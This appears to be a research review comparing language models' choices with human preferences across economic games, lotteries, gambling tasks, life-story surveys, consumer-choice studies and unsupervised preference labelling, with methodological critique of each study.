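Claiming $99 is never worse than claiming $100 and sometimes better, so game theorists say it weakly dominates $100. If both travellers rule out $100 for this reason, $98 dominates $99 in the same way, and the argument continues down to $2. People don't behave like this. Roberts and colleagues cite one experiment in which players chose claims in the mid-90s and another in which a larger penalty brought claims closer to the minimum. The second result is a puzzle for the theory because the argument is the same whatever the size of the penalty.

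In 2021, Roberts suggested that people may not be sure $99 is better than $100, so they never start lowering their claims, and that a larger penalty makes them surer. To look for the same effect in models, the team asked them to evaluate claims of $99 and $100 with penalties of $2 and $20. Solar and Mistral were indifferent when the penalty was $2 but partially preferred $99 when it was $20.

This matches the proposal, but the prompts allow a much simpler explanation. With the small penalty, the prompt gives the likely payments as $100 for a claim of $100 and $101 for a claim of $99. With the large penalty, they are $100 and $119. It also includes the sentence "You prefer options that will get the most money." A model doesn't have to reason about the other traveller, because the prompt already supplies the likely payments. It only has to compare $100 with $101 or $119, which is nearly the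 same as the points test.

"Indifferent" here means that the researchers found no consistent difference across the 50 copies, and a difference of one dollar may be too small for the method to detect. A useful control would offer plain payments of $100 and $101, with no airline and no second traveller. If Solar and Mistral were indifferent there too, we could not attribute their original indifference to the game.

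The comparison with people is also indirect, because the models never named a claim and we don't know whether they would have chosen one in the mid-90s. Roberts and colleagues still take the result as support for their account of human behaviour, arguing that the models learned the behaviour from human data. But the result supports their account only if the models' indifference has the same cause as people's, and the wording of the prompts is a more likely cause.

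### What the models had been trained on

This evidence bears on text-trained models only if the models tested had no post-training. The paper's "base models" are only the unperturbed copies, and Roberts and colleagues don't say which release of each model they used. The same name often covers both a pretrained model and a post-trained one. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes a pretrained model and a separate version, Mistral 7B – Instruct, trained further to follow instructions, and Llama 2 also has chat versions. If Roberts and colleagues used such versions, post-training could have taught the models which options to call "best".

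Solar and Mistral aren't independent cases either. Solar's developers started with Mistral's weights (the numbers it had learned in training), added layers, and trained the result further. The fact that both models are robust is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had learned separately.

Roberts and colleagues suspect that these two held up so well because of their attention mechanism, the part of a language model that lets it draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. Mistral's designers used sliding-window attention, in which each layer can draw only on tokens within a limited distance, so information from further back has to pass through the tokens in between. This may spread information across more of the network, so that switching off a few units does less damage.

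Mistral's window is too long for that relay to matter in these experiments. Jiang and colleagues give its length as 4,096 tokens, and information can in theory travel about 131,000 tokens across the model's 32 layers. The sample prompts are a few hundred tokens at most, and at that length sliding-window attention does exactly the same calculation as ordinary attention. It could have made a difference only during training, on texts longer than the window. Even that may not apply to every release, because version 0.2 of Mistral's Instruct model doesn't use a sliding window, according to *Can formal argumentative reasoning enhance LLMs performances?* (2024).

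Another part of the explanation lacks support. Roberts and colleagues say that Mistral's developers retrained Llama 2's weights, which would make the window the main difference between the brittle model and the robust one. Jiang and colleagues say only that their model's architecture resembles Llama's with a few changes, and they don't mention starting from Llama's weights. The two models may therefore differ in everything they learned. Roberts and colleagues call their reasoning inconclusive, and the cause of Mistral's robustness is still unknown.

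### Larger models in games

Larger models don't reliably show the sensitivity to stakes that Roberts and colleagues found. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models in standard economic games and found that they behaved very differently from people. OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated too much and responded little when the incentives changed. o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, came closer to maximising its own payoff.

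Repeated games show another difference. Elif Akata and colleagues (2023), whose work Roberts and colleagues summarise, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play the prisoner's dilemma over many rounds. Both models cooperated until the other player betrayed them, then refused to cooperate again, however many times the other player did. In a single round they would look generous, because they start by cooperating.

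### Lotteries in four cities

Lotteries involve no other player, so the choice depends only on how much risk the chooser will accept. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, with 1,307 people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing who had each answered nine or ten lottery questions in earlier transport surveys. One question in Sydney offered a choice between a sure payment of 8 and an even chance of 20 or 0.5.

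For every person in the surveys, the researchers gave the model that person's age, gender, education, income and city and told it to answer in that role. They ran each question three times and kept the majority answer. They then summarised the choices of the people and the models with a standard formula for the utility of a reward x:

U(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

The number r measures risk aversion. A chooser with r = 0 cares only about the average payment, a positive r means caution, and a negative r means a preference for risk.

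| City | People | r for people | r for GPT-4o | r for o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

The differences in r are easier to judge in money. The gamble with equal chances of paying 20 or 0.5 pays 10.25 on average. Under the formula, someone with the Sydney respondents' r of 0.420 would value it the same as a sure payment of about 7.3. The equivalent sure payment is about 5.6 at o1-mini's r and only about 1.7 at GPT-4o's. So if the formula describes its choices well, GPT-4o would turn down the gamble for a sure payment of 2, which few of the people it was imitating would do.

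GPT-4o was more risk-averse than residents in every city. Song and colleagues conclude that o1-mini is also more risk-averse than people, but in Hong Kong, by far the largest sample, it was less risk-averse than residents. In three cities, o1-mini was closer to people than GPT-4o was. In Dhaka, where all the respondents were taxi drivers, the two models were statistically indistinguishable.

The prompts included an instruction to focus on comparing the options' expected values (their average payments). A model that followed this instruction strictly would have an r of 0, so the instruction can't explain GPT-4o's caution and may even have reduced it. But the role-play makes the caution hard to interpret. A model answering as a 40-year-old woman in Hong Kong is predicting her choice, and a high r may mean that it overestimates how careful people are. The study therefore tests how the model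 predicts people's choices more directly than it tests any attitude to risk it has itself.

GPT-4o did poorly at forecasting particular groups. The distribution of human estimates differed in shape from city to city, and in one city it nearly had two peaks, while the models' distributions looked much the same everywhere. Prompting in Chinese moved both models further from the human figures in Hong Kong and Nanjing. The largest shift was for GPT-4o in Nanjing, where r rose from 0.357 to 0.951, compared with 0.130 for people. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had learned mostly from English text, but they didn't test this.

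### Gambling over many rounds

People often have to learn from experience which risks are worth taking. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, recruited 360 students in Xi'an, China, 120 for each of three psychological tests. They gave the same instructions to GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. All five models had been post-trained, so the results don't show what a model would learn from text alone.

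The Iowa Gambling Task has four decks of cards. Two pay well at first, but their large penalties make them worse in the long run than the other two, which pay less at a time. Players have to learn this over 80 rounds. All five models chose the good decks more often than the students did, and four of them scored close to two standard learning algorithms.

The models also differed from people in how they chose between the two good decks, which have the same long-run value. In the last ten rounds the students chose each deck about equally often. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini favoured the deck with rarer penalties, while o4-mini and DeepSeek favoured the one with smaller, more frequent penalties. The researchers fitted a psychological model of learning to the choices and estimated that all five language models were more consistent than people and more sensitive to outcomes, and that all except GPT-4o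 reacted more strongly to losses.

Memory may explain some of this gap. In each round, the prompt listed the language model's previous choices and their results. The students saw only the result of each round and a running total, so they had to remember how each deck had behaved. A student with a complete written record might have found the good decks sooner too. The Iowa results are therefore better evidence of a difference in performance than in preference.

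The Cambridge Gambling Task requires little learning. Players see ten boxes, some red and some blue, and guess the colour of the one that hides a coin. They then stake 5, 25, 50, 75 or 95 percent of their current score on the guess. The models nearly always picked the more common colour, while the students sometimes picked the other one, especially when the split was close to even.

The models and students differed more in how much they bet. Students bet cautiously, around 25 percent, when the boxes were nearly balanced and raised their bets as the odds improved. The models changed their bets much less. DeepSeek and o4-mini bet around 90 percent whatever the odds, and Claude stayed above 60 percent. GPT-4o generally bet less than half. Gemini typically bet less than 30 percent but raised its bets noticeably at the safest odds. Two of the models were more risk-averse than people, and three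 were less so. GPT-4o was on the cautious side, as it was in the four-city study.

Li and colleagues call the models near-optimal because their benchmark is the strategy with the highest expected score, which stakes 95 percent every time. DeepSeek and o4-mini did finish with the highest totals. But a different goal gives a different optimum. Suppose a player wants the score to grow as steadily as possible over many rounds. If the more common colour hides the coin with probability p and the player stakes a fraction f, the average growth per round, on a logarithmic scale, is

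p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Long-run growth is highest when f = 2p − 1, known to gamblers as the Kelly rule. With six boxes of one colour and four of the other, the best stake is 20 percent of the score. With nine and one, it is 80 percent. The students came close to this rule, betting about a quarter of their score at poor odds and more at good ones. At six to four, staking 90 percent every round would shrink a typical score by about 40 percent per round, even though the average across many players would rise. So the students may have been good at increasing a typical score rather than the average. They also had a financial incentive, since half of their average payment of 30 yuan depended on their scores.

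Psychologists see a person's failure to adjust bets to the odds as a warning sign associated with addiction and depression. Li and colleagues mention this to show how misleading it could be to substitute a model for a human participant.

In the third test, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, players must discover a hidden rule and notice when it changes, so the results reveal little about preferences. Four of the five models made more correct matches than the students. These models mostly erred by sticking with a rule after it had changed, whereas most of the students' errors were random.

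Li and colleagues also tested whether different instructions would change GPT-4o's behavior. They changed the story, rescaled the scores, and had it play people of various ages, genders and ethnicities. In some versions they told it to play someone who likes taking risks, and in others someone who avoids them. The overall pattern of its decisions stayed the same.

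## Do models value goods, trips and whole lives as people do?

GPT-5.4 predicts which of two lives an American will choose almost as accurately as always guessing the life most Americans prefer. Studies of ordinary purchases have found that models agree with people much less. Models have valued some hotel features at several times what people would pay and others at less than people would pay, and they have been less likely than British households to choose a gas boiler.

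Gambles and games have numerical payoffs, but a life story doesn't include a dollar value for a year of life. A model that weighs money against years of life as people do must therefore have learned their relative value in training.

### The life-story survey

Pay in dangerous jobs is a poor guide to what people would give up for a longer life. Abdel Haq and colleagues instead asked people to choose between completed lives, so nobody had to judge a small change in the risk of death.

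The researchers started from 28 template stories, half about women and half about men. Within each story they randomly varied five things: the age at death (60 to 90), the household income (from two thirds to four thirds of a typical figure for the occupation), the era of birth, whether the story included a sentence about hardship at work, and whether it included one about good health. In the folk musician's story, the hardship sentence mentions her lack of privacy on the road and her arguments with her siblings about the band's direction. This produced 21,270 different pairs of stories. Because the researchers added the hardship sentence at random, they can separate its effect on people's choices from that of the rest of the story.

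People took the survey in the spring of 2025 and spent a median of 2.2 minutes on each pair. The team excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a pair or failed checks for AI-written answers. The final sample, weighted to resemble the adult population, had 29,748 choices from 2,907 people. GPT-5.4 then received the same pairs, one at a time. In one version it had to answer "A" or "B" immediately, and in the other it reasoned first.

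| | People | GPT-5.4, direct answer | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a random person's choice | 0.217 | 0.326 | 0.356 |
| Correlation with its own (or their own) earlier choice | 0.489 | 0.832 | 0.876 |
| Share of answers that behave as random | 30% | 9% | 6% |
| "Majority following rate" | – | 86% | 92% |
| Slope of story values against people's | – | 1.00 | 1.28 |
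| Value of longevity, compared with people's | – | +44% | +126% |
| Value of avoiding hardship at work, compared with people's | – | −32% | +75% |
| Pull towards the story shown first (people = 1) | 1 | −5.15 | 1.68 |

The correlations in the top row are easier to picture as rates of agreement. Each story wins about half the time overall, so a correlation of 0.217 means that two people who see the same pair agree 61 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 agrees with a random person about 66 percent of the time when it answers directly and 68 percent when it reasons first.

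### Correcting for noise

To estimate how much of GPT-5.4's advantage over a human predictor comes from lower noise, Abdel Haq and colleagues used the pairs that the same person saw twice.

Suppose a person answers from a settled preference with probability 1 − ν and picks at random with probability ν. Write one answer as +1 and the other as −1. A random pick averages zero, so two answers by the same person are correlated only to the extent that both come from the preference:

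(1 − ν)² = 0.489

The square root of 0.489 is 0.70, so the noise rate ν is 0.30, meaning that people behave as if they chose at random 30 percent of the time. Half of those random picks match their preference, so they go against it about 15 percent of the time. For GPT-5.4's direct answers, the square root of 0.832 is 0.912, so the noise rate is 9 percent.

People also disagree with one another for real. Let q be the share who truly prefer the first story in a pair. The correlation between two different people is then

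(1 − ν)² × average of (2q − 1)² = 0.217

which makes the average of (2q − 1)² about 0.44. To get from this figure to the size of a typical majority, the team had to assume a shape for the distribution of q across pairs. They used a symmetric beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With that assumption, about 80 percent of people truly prefer the more popular life in an average pair, and the average lead of the majority over the minority, |2q − 1|, is 0.592.

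A model that always followed the true majority, but had GPT-5.4's own noise, would have a correlation with people's answers of

0.699 × 0.912 × 0.592 = 0.377

The three factors are the human noise, the model's noise and the majority's lead. GPT-5.4's correlation was 0.326, which is 86 percent of the ceiling of 0.377. This percentage is the "majority following rate". For the reasoned answers, the ceiling is 0.39 and the rate is 92 percent.

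The name of the rate is misleading. The paper's appendix assumes that the model identifies the majority's choice with probability 0.86 and otherwise picks one of the two stories at random. Half of those random picks also match the majority's choice. Under these assumptions, the direct answers match the majority's choice in about 93 percent of pairs and the reasoned answers in about 96 percent, ignoring noise between repeated answers.

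The calculation also assumes that the model is as likely to fail on a pair that divides people evenly as on one where nearly everyone agrees. A model would probably fail more often on the close calls, where mistakes lower the correlation only slightly. With the distribution that Abdel Haq and colleagues fitted, GPT-5.4 could oppose the majority in about a quarter of all pairs and still have a correlation of 0.326, if those were the most evenly divided pairs (majorities of up to about two to one). The data therefore give much stronger support to a claim about pairs on which people broadly agree than to a claim about every pair.

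GPT-5.4 still has an advantage after we remove the estimated noise from both sides. Two people then have a correlation of 0.44, while the model's direct answers have a correlation of 0.51 with people's. The remaining advantage probably comes from siding with majorities, since a randomly chosen person is in the minority a fifth of the time. But the gap could be due to chance, because the human figure has a standard error of about 0.09 after this correction. The same uncertainty is why the team can't rule out that the model always sides with the majority.

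### What people and the model would pay for a better life

A model could pick the popular life by noticing which story sounds happier, so Abdel Haq and colleagues also estimated how much income each part of a life is worth. They divided each attribute's effect on choices by the effect of income. Noise cancels out in this ratio. If a fifth of all answers were random, every effect would shrink by a fifth and the ratios would stay the same.

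The team first looked at the parts of each template story that were not randomised, such as the family, career, hobbies and cause of death. A story with a value of 0.5 is as attractive as the average story would be with about 65 percent more income. When the model answered directly, its values for the 28 stories rose one for one with people's (a slope of 1.00), and the human values accounted for 84 percent of the variation in the model's. The team says the exact match is probably a coincidence, since the standard error of the slope is 0.2. When the model reasoned before answering, the slope was 1.28 and the share fell to 58 percent.

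The results for single attributes are weaker. Suppose people would give up 10 percent of their income for a certain increase in length of life. GPT-5.4's direct answers imply giving up about 14 percent for the same increase, and its reasoned answers about 21 percent. If people would give up 10 percent to avoid a hardship at work, its direct answers imply 7 percent and its reasoned answers 17 percent. Human answers about good health and era of birth were too noisy for a useful comparison.

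Abdel Haq and colleagues can't reject equality between the direct answers and the human values, but this is a weak result because the margins of error are so wide. The two estimates also differ from the human values in opposite directions. If we leave income out and compare longevity with hardship, the direct answers give longevity about 2.1 times the weight that people give it. A rough calculation from the published standard errors, treating the estimates as independent, suggests that this is more than sampling error.

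The estimated value of longevity also varied by model. Across all eight set-ups, which included six other OpenAI models, it ranged from 72 percent below the human figure (GPT-4o mini) to 126 percent above it (GPT-5.4 with reasoning). GPT-4o came closest, at 5 percent below, although it predicted individual choices less well than GPT-5.4. The three set-ups that reasoned first all gave longevity and hardship more weight relative to income than people did. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws the model towards the most striking features of a story, which would help it pick the life most people prefer but not help it weigh one quantity against another.

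GPT-5.4 seemed to differ most from people in how the order of the stories affected its choices. People slightly favored the story they saw first. The model's direct answers favored the second story, with a bias about five times as strong, while its reasoned answers favored the first a little more strongly than people did. The team had labeled the options "A" and "B" because GPT-4o showed little bias with those labels in a pilot, but this did not hold for GPT-5.4. The order was random, so the bias can't distort the average values, but it may explain some of the model's apparent failures to identify the majority choice. In the team's calculation, a model that picks the second story whenever it is unsure would look the same as one that picks at random and then sticks to its pick.

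### Hotel rooms, boilers and consumer goods

Researchers usually compare models with shoppers by estimating willingness to pay, the extra amount a feature is worth to the chooser. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had three models choose between pairs of rooms in a Hong Kong hotel. They compared the results with a study of human guests by Masiero and colleagues (2015). The rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night. The table gives values in Hong Kong dollars, averaged over both orders of presenting the options.

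| Feature | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 252 | 240 | 352 |
| Each floor higher | 22 | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 787 | 1,411 | 1,701 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 226 | 161 | 258 | 421 |
| Guest smartphone | 164 | 159 | 378 | 1,273 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 421 | 730 | 1,425 |

Like people, the models treated each feature as desirable and a higher price as a drawback in every row. But people valued the view most, and none of the models did. Llama 3.3 70B would have paid almost the price of the cheapest room for the right to cancel.

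The wording of the prompt explains part of the difference. The prompt described the view in two words but the club at some length, including breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When the researchers cut the description of the club, the club's value fell by about half in all three models. When they added famous people's boats and distant sunsets to the harbour view, the view's value nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two. Some increase is reasonable, because the added details describe a better view. But comparing the models with human guests means little unless both read the same description, and these guests had answered a different questionnaire ten years earlier.

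Reusens and colleagues also told the models to choose on behalf of a user, not to predict what guests would choose, and they use the human prices only to help interpret the results. A cautious assistant might reasonably insist on free cancellation for someone whose plans it doesn't know. The study is therefore stronger evidence about how models choose than about what they know of hotel guests. It also leaves out the four smaller models that performed worst, which the team dropped because of problems such as always taking the first room or appearing to prefer higher prices.

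*Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models* (Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar, 2025) tested how well models could predict people's heating choices. In a UK survey, 561 people each answered three sets of six questions. In one set, they chose between a gas boiler, a hydrogen-ready boiler and a heat pump, with costs, subsidies and emissions that varied from question to question. In another, they chose between no, minor and major insulation work. The third set was about who would own and control the equipment. The models had to predict each person's answer to the sixth question in a set.

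A random guess would be right a third of the time. When given only the age and size of the person's home, GPT-3.5 was right 37 percent of the time, Mistral 41 percent, Llama 3.1 42 percent and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 47 percent. A mixed logit model, a statistical model of choice that allows tastes to differ between people, reached 60 percent. The comparison favours the statistical model, because the researchers had fitted it to human choices from the survey, but it does show that people's answers were considerably more predictable than the language models' accuracy suggested.

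The language models all erred in the same direction, choosing the gas boiler and the option of no insulation work less often than people did. The gap was largest for GPT-3.5. The researchers suspect that developers train models towards socially approved answers. The training text could have the same effect, since people who write about heat pumps may be keener on them than people who just need to heat a house. The study can't separate these explanations.

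The evidence on consumer goods is mixed. *Using LLMs for Market Research*, a working paper by Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025), has become a standard reference for the idea that models can stand in for shoppers, and both the hotel study and the heating study cite a 2024 version as showing close agreement. The current abstract is much more guarded, describing the models' estimates of willingness to pay as sometimes comparable with human ones but often inaccurate. Some estimates even have the wrong sign, meaning that a model's answers imply paying to avoid a feature that people would pay to have. Training a model further on earlier survey answers brought it closer to people, even for new features of the same kind of product, but not for other kinds of product or for differences between groups of customers. If the models already had a general sense of what people want from products and needed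 only a small correction, we would expect the correction to carry over more widely.

### Telling the model who is choosing

A model may have learned how tastes vary between people, as well as what people prefer on average. If so, a description of the person choosing should improve its predictions. The life-story survey left plenty of room for improvement. The team estimated that a noiseless predictor would agree with people's answers about 71 percent of the time if it used only the majority's preference, and about 85 percent of the time if it used each person's own.

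Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children. In a further version they added the person's answers to eight attitude questions, including whether they would rather have a longer life with fewer luxuries or a shorter one with more comfort. For direct answers, the demographic details raised the correlation between the model's choices and the person's from 0.326 to 0.330, and adding the attitudes raised it to 0.356. For reasoned answers, adding the attitudes lowered it from 0.356 to 0.331. The added information changed the model's choices substantially and made them less consistent, but brought them no closer overall to the person's. The model's reasoned values for the 28 stories became much less accurate, with the slope falling from 1.28 to 0.41.

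This could mean that GPT-5.4 hasn't learned how attitudes affect such choices, or that attitudes have little effect on them. Regressing people's choices on the same eight answers would help show which is true.

In the hotel study, a description of the guest changed the models' choices far too much. In the human survey, business travellers valued club access at HK$513 and leisure travellers valued it at HK$411. When Reusens and colleagues told Gemini that the user was on a business trip with all expenses paid, its estimated value rose to HK$92,562. When they described a student travelling on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time. Willingness to pay is calculated by dividing by the effect of price on choices, so it becomes very large when the user has little reason to care about price, and the HK$92,562 shouldn't be read as an amount Gemini would actually pay. But real business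 travellers still seem to care about price, and real students still pay something for comfort.

Even a description that gives almost no information about the respondent can have a large effect. When Mohammadi added one sentence saying that the respondent was a consumer, Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight fell from 0.915 to about 0.5. Two sentences about a budget-conscious consumer raised it to almost 1. The first result is hard to attribute to knowledge of consumers, because almost anyone who buys a flight is a consumer.

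A person's past choices have been more useful for predicting their next one than descriptions of the person. In the heating study, demographic details barely affected accuracy, and statements about the person's values and attitudes lowered it in all four models, to below chance in three. But when the prompt included the person's answers to the previous five questions in the set, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 47 to 77 percent, higher than the mixed logit model's. The other three models improved to about 50 percent. Part of DeepSeek's success may have come from repeating earlier answers, since a person who has chosen the heat pump five times will probably choose it again. A rule that repeated each person's most common answer would be a good benchmark.

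*Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI*, a 2026 working paper, reports more encouraging results for predicting the payment people would demand to give up various digital and traditional goods. Rich information about a person beyond demographics significantly improved the models' predictions, though performance varied between goods and between groups. These findings are compatible if the value of personal information depends on how directly it bears on the choice. Five earlier choices between the same heating systems show a person's taste in heating more directly than their age and education do.

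### Typical choices and the spread around them

A model that finds the most popular answer may still represent a population poorly. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared eight language models with ten decision models, a new kind of system trained to choose between listed options. A decision model returns a probability for every option instead of writing an answer, so its output is already a distribution.

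One test used a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which asks Americans what they would do if their household income turned out 10 percent higher or lower than expected. Each question has seven possible answers, such as saving all the extra money or spending some and saving some. The researchers gave each model descriptions of 1,000 real households. They then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, to measure how far the model's distribution of answers was from the human one.

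Six of the eight language models did worse on this measure than a uniform distribution, which gives all seven answers the same probability. They scored between 1.22 and 2.47, compared with 0.66 for the uniform distribution, because they repeated the same few answers across households. The exceptions were GLM Flash and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The four leading decision models were closer to people than any of the language models were, but neither group's answers were consistently more typical.

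The other non-game test used a field experiment by Mas and Pallais (2017), in which applicants to a call centre chose between a standard office job and one with different working arrangements, such as working from home. The pay gap between the two jobs varied across applicants. As the pay for one job rose, the share of applicants who chose it rose gradually, because people value flexibility differently. The language models tended to switch abruptly, nearly always choosing one job below a certain pay gap and the other above it. On average, the best decision model's curve was $1.14 an hour away from the human curve, and the best language model's was $1.55 away.

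We would expect a single consistent chooser to switch suddenly, so this pattern shows that one model asked repeatedly is a bad substitute for a crowd, not that the models misjudge what flexibility is worth. Mas and Pallais estimated that 25 to 30 percent of their applicants weren't paying attention, while nearly all the models had an inattention rate close to zero. Saxena and colleagues removed the estimated inattention before comparing the curves.

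How a model produces its answer seems to matter, not just the text it learned from. One of the decision models, AnyJev, runs on the same small Qwen network that Saxena and colleagues tested as an ordinary language model. For jobs, AnyJev came within $1.46 of the human curve, while the language model was about $2.10 away. On the spending survey, however, AnyJev did little better than the uniform distribution. In five classic economic games, the best decision models again matched the spread of human choices more closely, but the language models were better at finding the typical choice.

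### What unpublished answers rule out

All the human data in the last comparison were public before developers trained the models, so the training data very likely included the results, as Saxena and colleagues acknowledge. This problem, called contamination, makes good agreement between models and people hard to interpret. A model trained on reports that people in the ultimatum game tend to offer an even split can repeat that finding without having learned more broadly what people prefer.

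Using unpublished human data is the best protection against the results having been in a model's training data. But whether the data were published doesn't determine how well models match people. The life-story survey and the heating survey both used unpublished data and reached very different results, and models missed most of the hotel prices even though these had been in print for about ten years. The two unpublished surveys differ in too many ways to attribute their different results to one cause. The life-story survey used GPT-5.4, a far stronger model than the four in the heating study, and people write much more about good and bad lives than about hydrogen-ready boilers.

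Because the survey answers were unpublished, GPT-5.4 can't have memorised them. But it could have read earlier research on what people will pay for safety or a longer life, and some of its agreement with the survey may come from there. Abdel Haq and colleagues think a likelier source is novels, obituaries and online discussions of career regret, which are full of judgements about which lives are enviable. Their results fit that idea but don't test it, since they didn't vary what the model had read.

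Secrecy also doesn't rule out post-training as a source of the agreement, since nearly all the models in these studies had been through it. Human raters who reward sensible, sympathetic answers could teach a model to favour long lives and stable marriages without ever showing it a life story. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1 had a correlation of 0.329 with people's choices and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini 0.268, but this comparison can't settle the question because the two may differ in their later training as well as in size. A more direct test would be to give the same 21,270 pairs to an open model before and after post-training, which would show how much of the agreement was already there. This would be easy to run, because the prompt for direct answers already ends in an unfinished sentence, which a base model can complete as readily as an assistant can.

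## Can a model tell which of two answers people prefer before it has seen any ratings?

A language model can often tell which of two answers people prefer before it has seen any ratings, if the preference is widely shared, such as a preference for helpful answers. In the best-known test, a base model that had received no human ratings agreed with the majority of raters on about two thirds of the items. It did no better than chance at predicting a preference the researchers had made up, which was for poems that mention the sun.

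Each test item has one request, two written answers and a record of which answer people chose. In one item from Alpaca, a public collection of such items, the request is for a medium-level sudoku puzzle. Answer A says that a puzzle is attached. Answer B begins by explaining that a sudoku has 81 squares in a nine-by-nine grid. The model has to judge whether answer A is more helpful and harmless than answer B.

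The options here are pieces of text, unlike the flats and hotel rooms in earlier tests. A researcher can therefore ask the model which answer is better or compare the probabilities it assigns to them.

### How ratings normally become a score

Developers usually fit a reward model, which scores each answer, to thousands of human choices. For pairs of answers, according to *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026), the standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the two answers have scores r_A and r_B, then

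P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. These figures come from the two-option case of the formula that Ziegler and colleagues used for sets of four texts.

Developers normally build the reward model from a language model, because judging an answer requires understanding it. The reward model's accuracy therefore reflects what it learned from both text and ratings. To measure the text's contribution, researchers have to test a model that hasn't been trained on ratings.

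### Early tests at Anthropic

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested pretrained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The researchers wrote about 200 comparisons themselves, roughly fifty each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a mixed category. They scored each answer by how much the request raised its probability:

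log [ P(answer | request) / P(answer) ]

Dividing by P(answer) removes much of the disadvantage that long answers have. The team reports that this choice of score significantly affected the results.

Larger models did somewhat better even without special prompting. They improved further when the prompt began with 14 invented conversations featuring a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The conversations never showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but they improved the larger models' judgements about harmlessness. The models did best on honesty, which the researchers found ironic because the same models made things up in conversation.

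The conversations show the model what a good answer looks like, but they contain no comparisons, so they aren't preference labels. The researchers also decided for themselves which choices were "right". They didn't try to separate good values from general ability, so a larger model may have scored better partly because it had learned more facts.

The same study found that on tasks with many grades of quality, such as summarising, models trained on ranked pairs did much better than models trained to imitate good text. On pass-or-fail tasks there was little difference. The study also found that models needed fewer human ratings if they were first trained on public data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia that carried signs of people's preferences. If a forum page in the pretraining text shows how many votes each answer received, even a base model has seen a kind of rating.

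### Finding labels that fit together

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked a base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, to judge the Alpaca pairs directly. It was right only about half the time, no better than guessing, even with a prompt developed from Anthropic's earlier work. The team suspected that the model had learned more than its answers showed.

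Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives the model a large set of unlabelled comparisons and searches for the set of true-or-false labels that fit together best. The score for a set of labels D is

U(D) = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled items) − (number of contradictions)

where xᵢ is a comparison, yᵢ is its label, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is high when the model can guess each label from the rest. The second part penalises contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true.

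The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step the algorithm picks an item, gives it the label that is most probable under the model given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it may still keep the change, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on. The algorithm can return to items it has already labelled, so it can correct early mistakes.

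Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. The first is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the second is the reverse. The other two compare writing correct code with cheating on the tests that check it. The rule against contradictions leaves four ways to label these claims. Two of them apply different standards to the two pairs, for example by favouring honesty in one and cheating in the other. The other two are equally consistent, with one always favouring the honest option and the other always favouring the dishonest one. The model scores the honest labelling higher because of what it has already learned about the word "harmless", so the search depends on a standard the model picked up from text.

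*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why this can work. Labels to which a pretrained model assigns high joint probability also have short descriptions under that model, and favouring short descriptions is a standard protection against fitting noise. The paper calls the whole process, including pretraining, semi-supervised. The search uses no human labels, but the model was pretrained on a great deal of human writing.

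The researchers trained Llama on about 2,000 items that it had labelled in this way and tested it on 933 others.

| Source of the labels used to train Llama | Agreement with raters on Alpaca |
|---|---|
| The model's own labels, found by ICM | 68.0% |
| Human raters | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o, a post-trained model | 65.2% |

The lead over human labels is less impressive than it looks because each human training label came from one person, while the test used the majority view of four. The human-trained model therefore learned from noisier judgements than those it was tested on. With 933 test items, each percentage also has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, but the improvement from 50 to 68 percent is much too large to be explained by that.

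Wen and colleagues showed a limit of ICM with pairs of poems written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only one poem in each pair mentioned the sun, and they counted that poem as the better one. They told Llama only to judge which poem was better. As they had expected, ICM performed no better than guessing, because nothing Llama had learned about good poems favored mentioning the sun. They describe this preference as not "salient" to the model.

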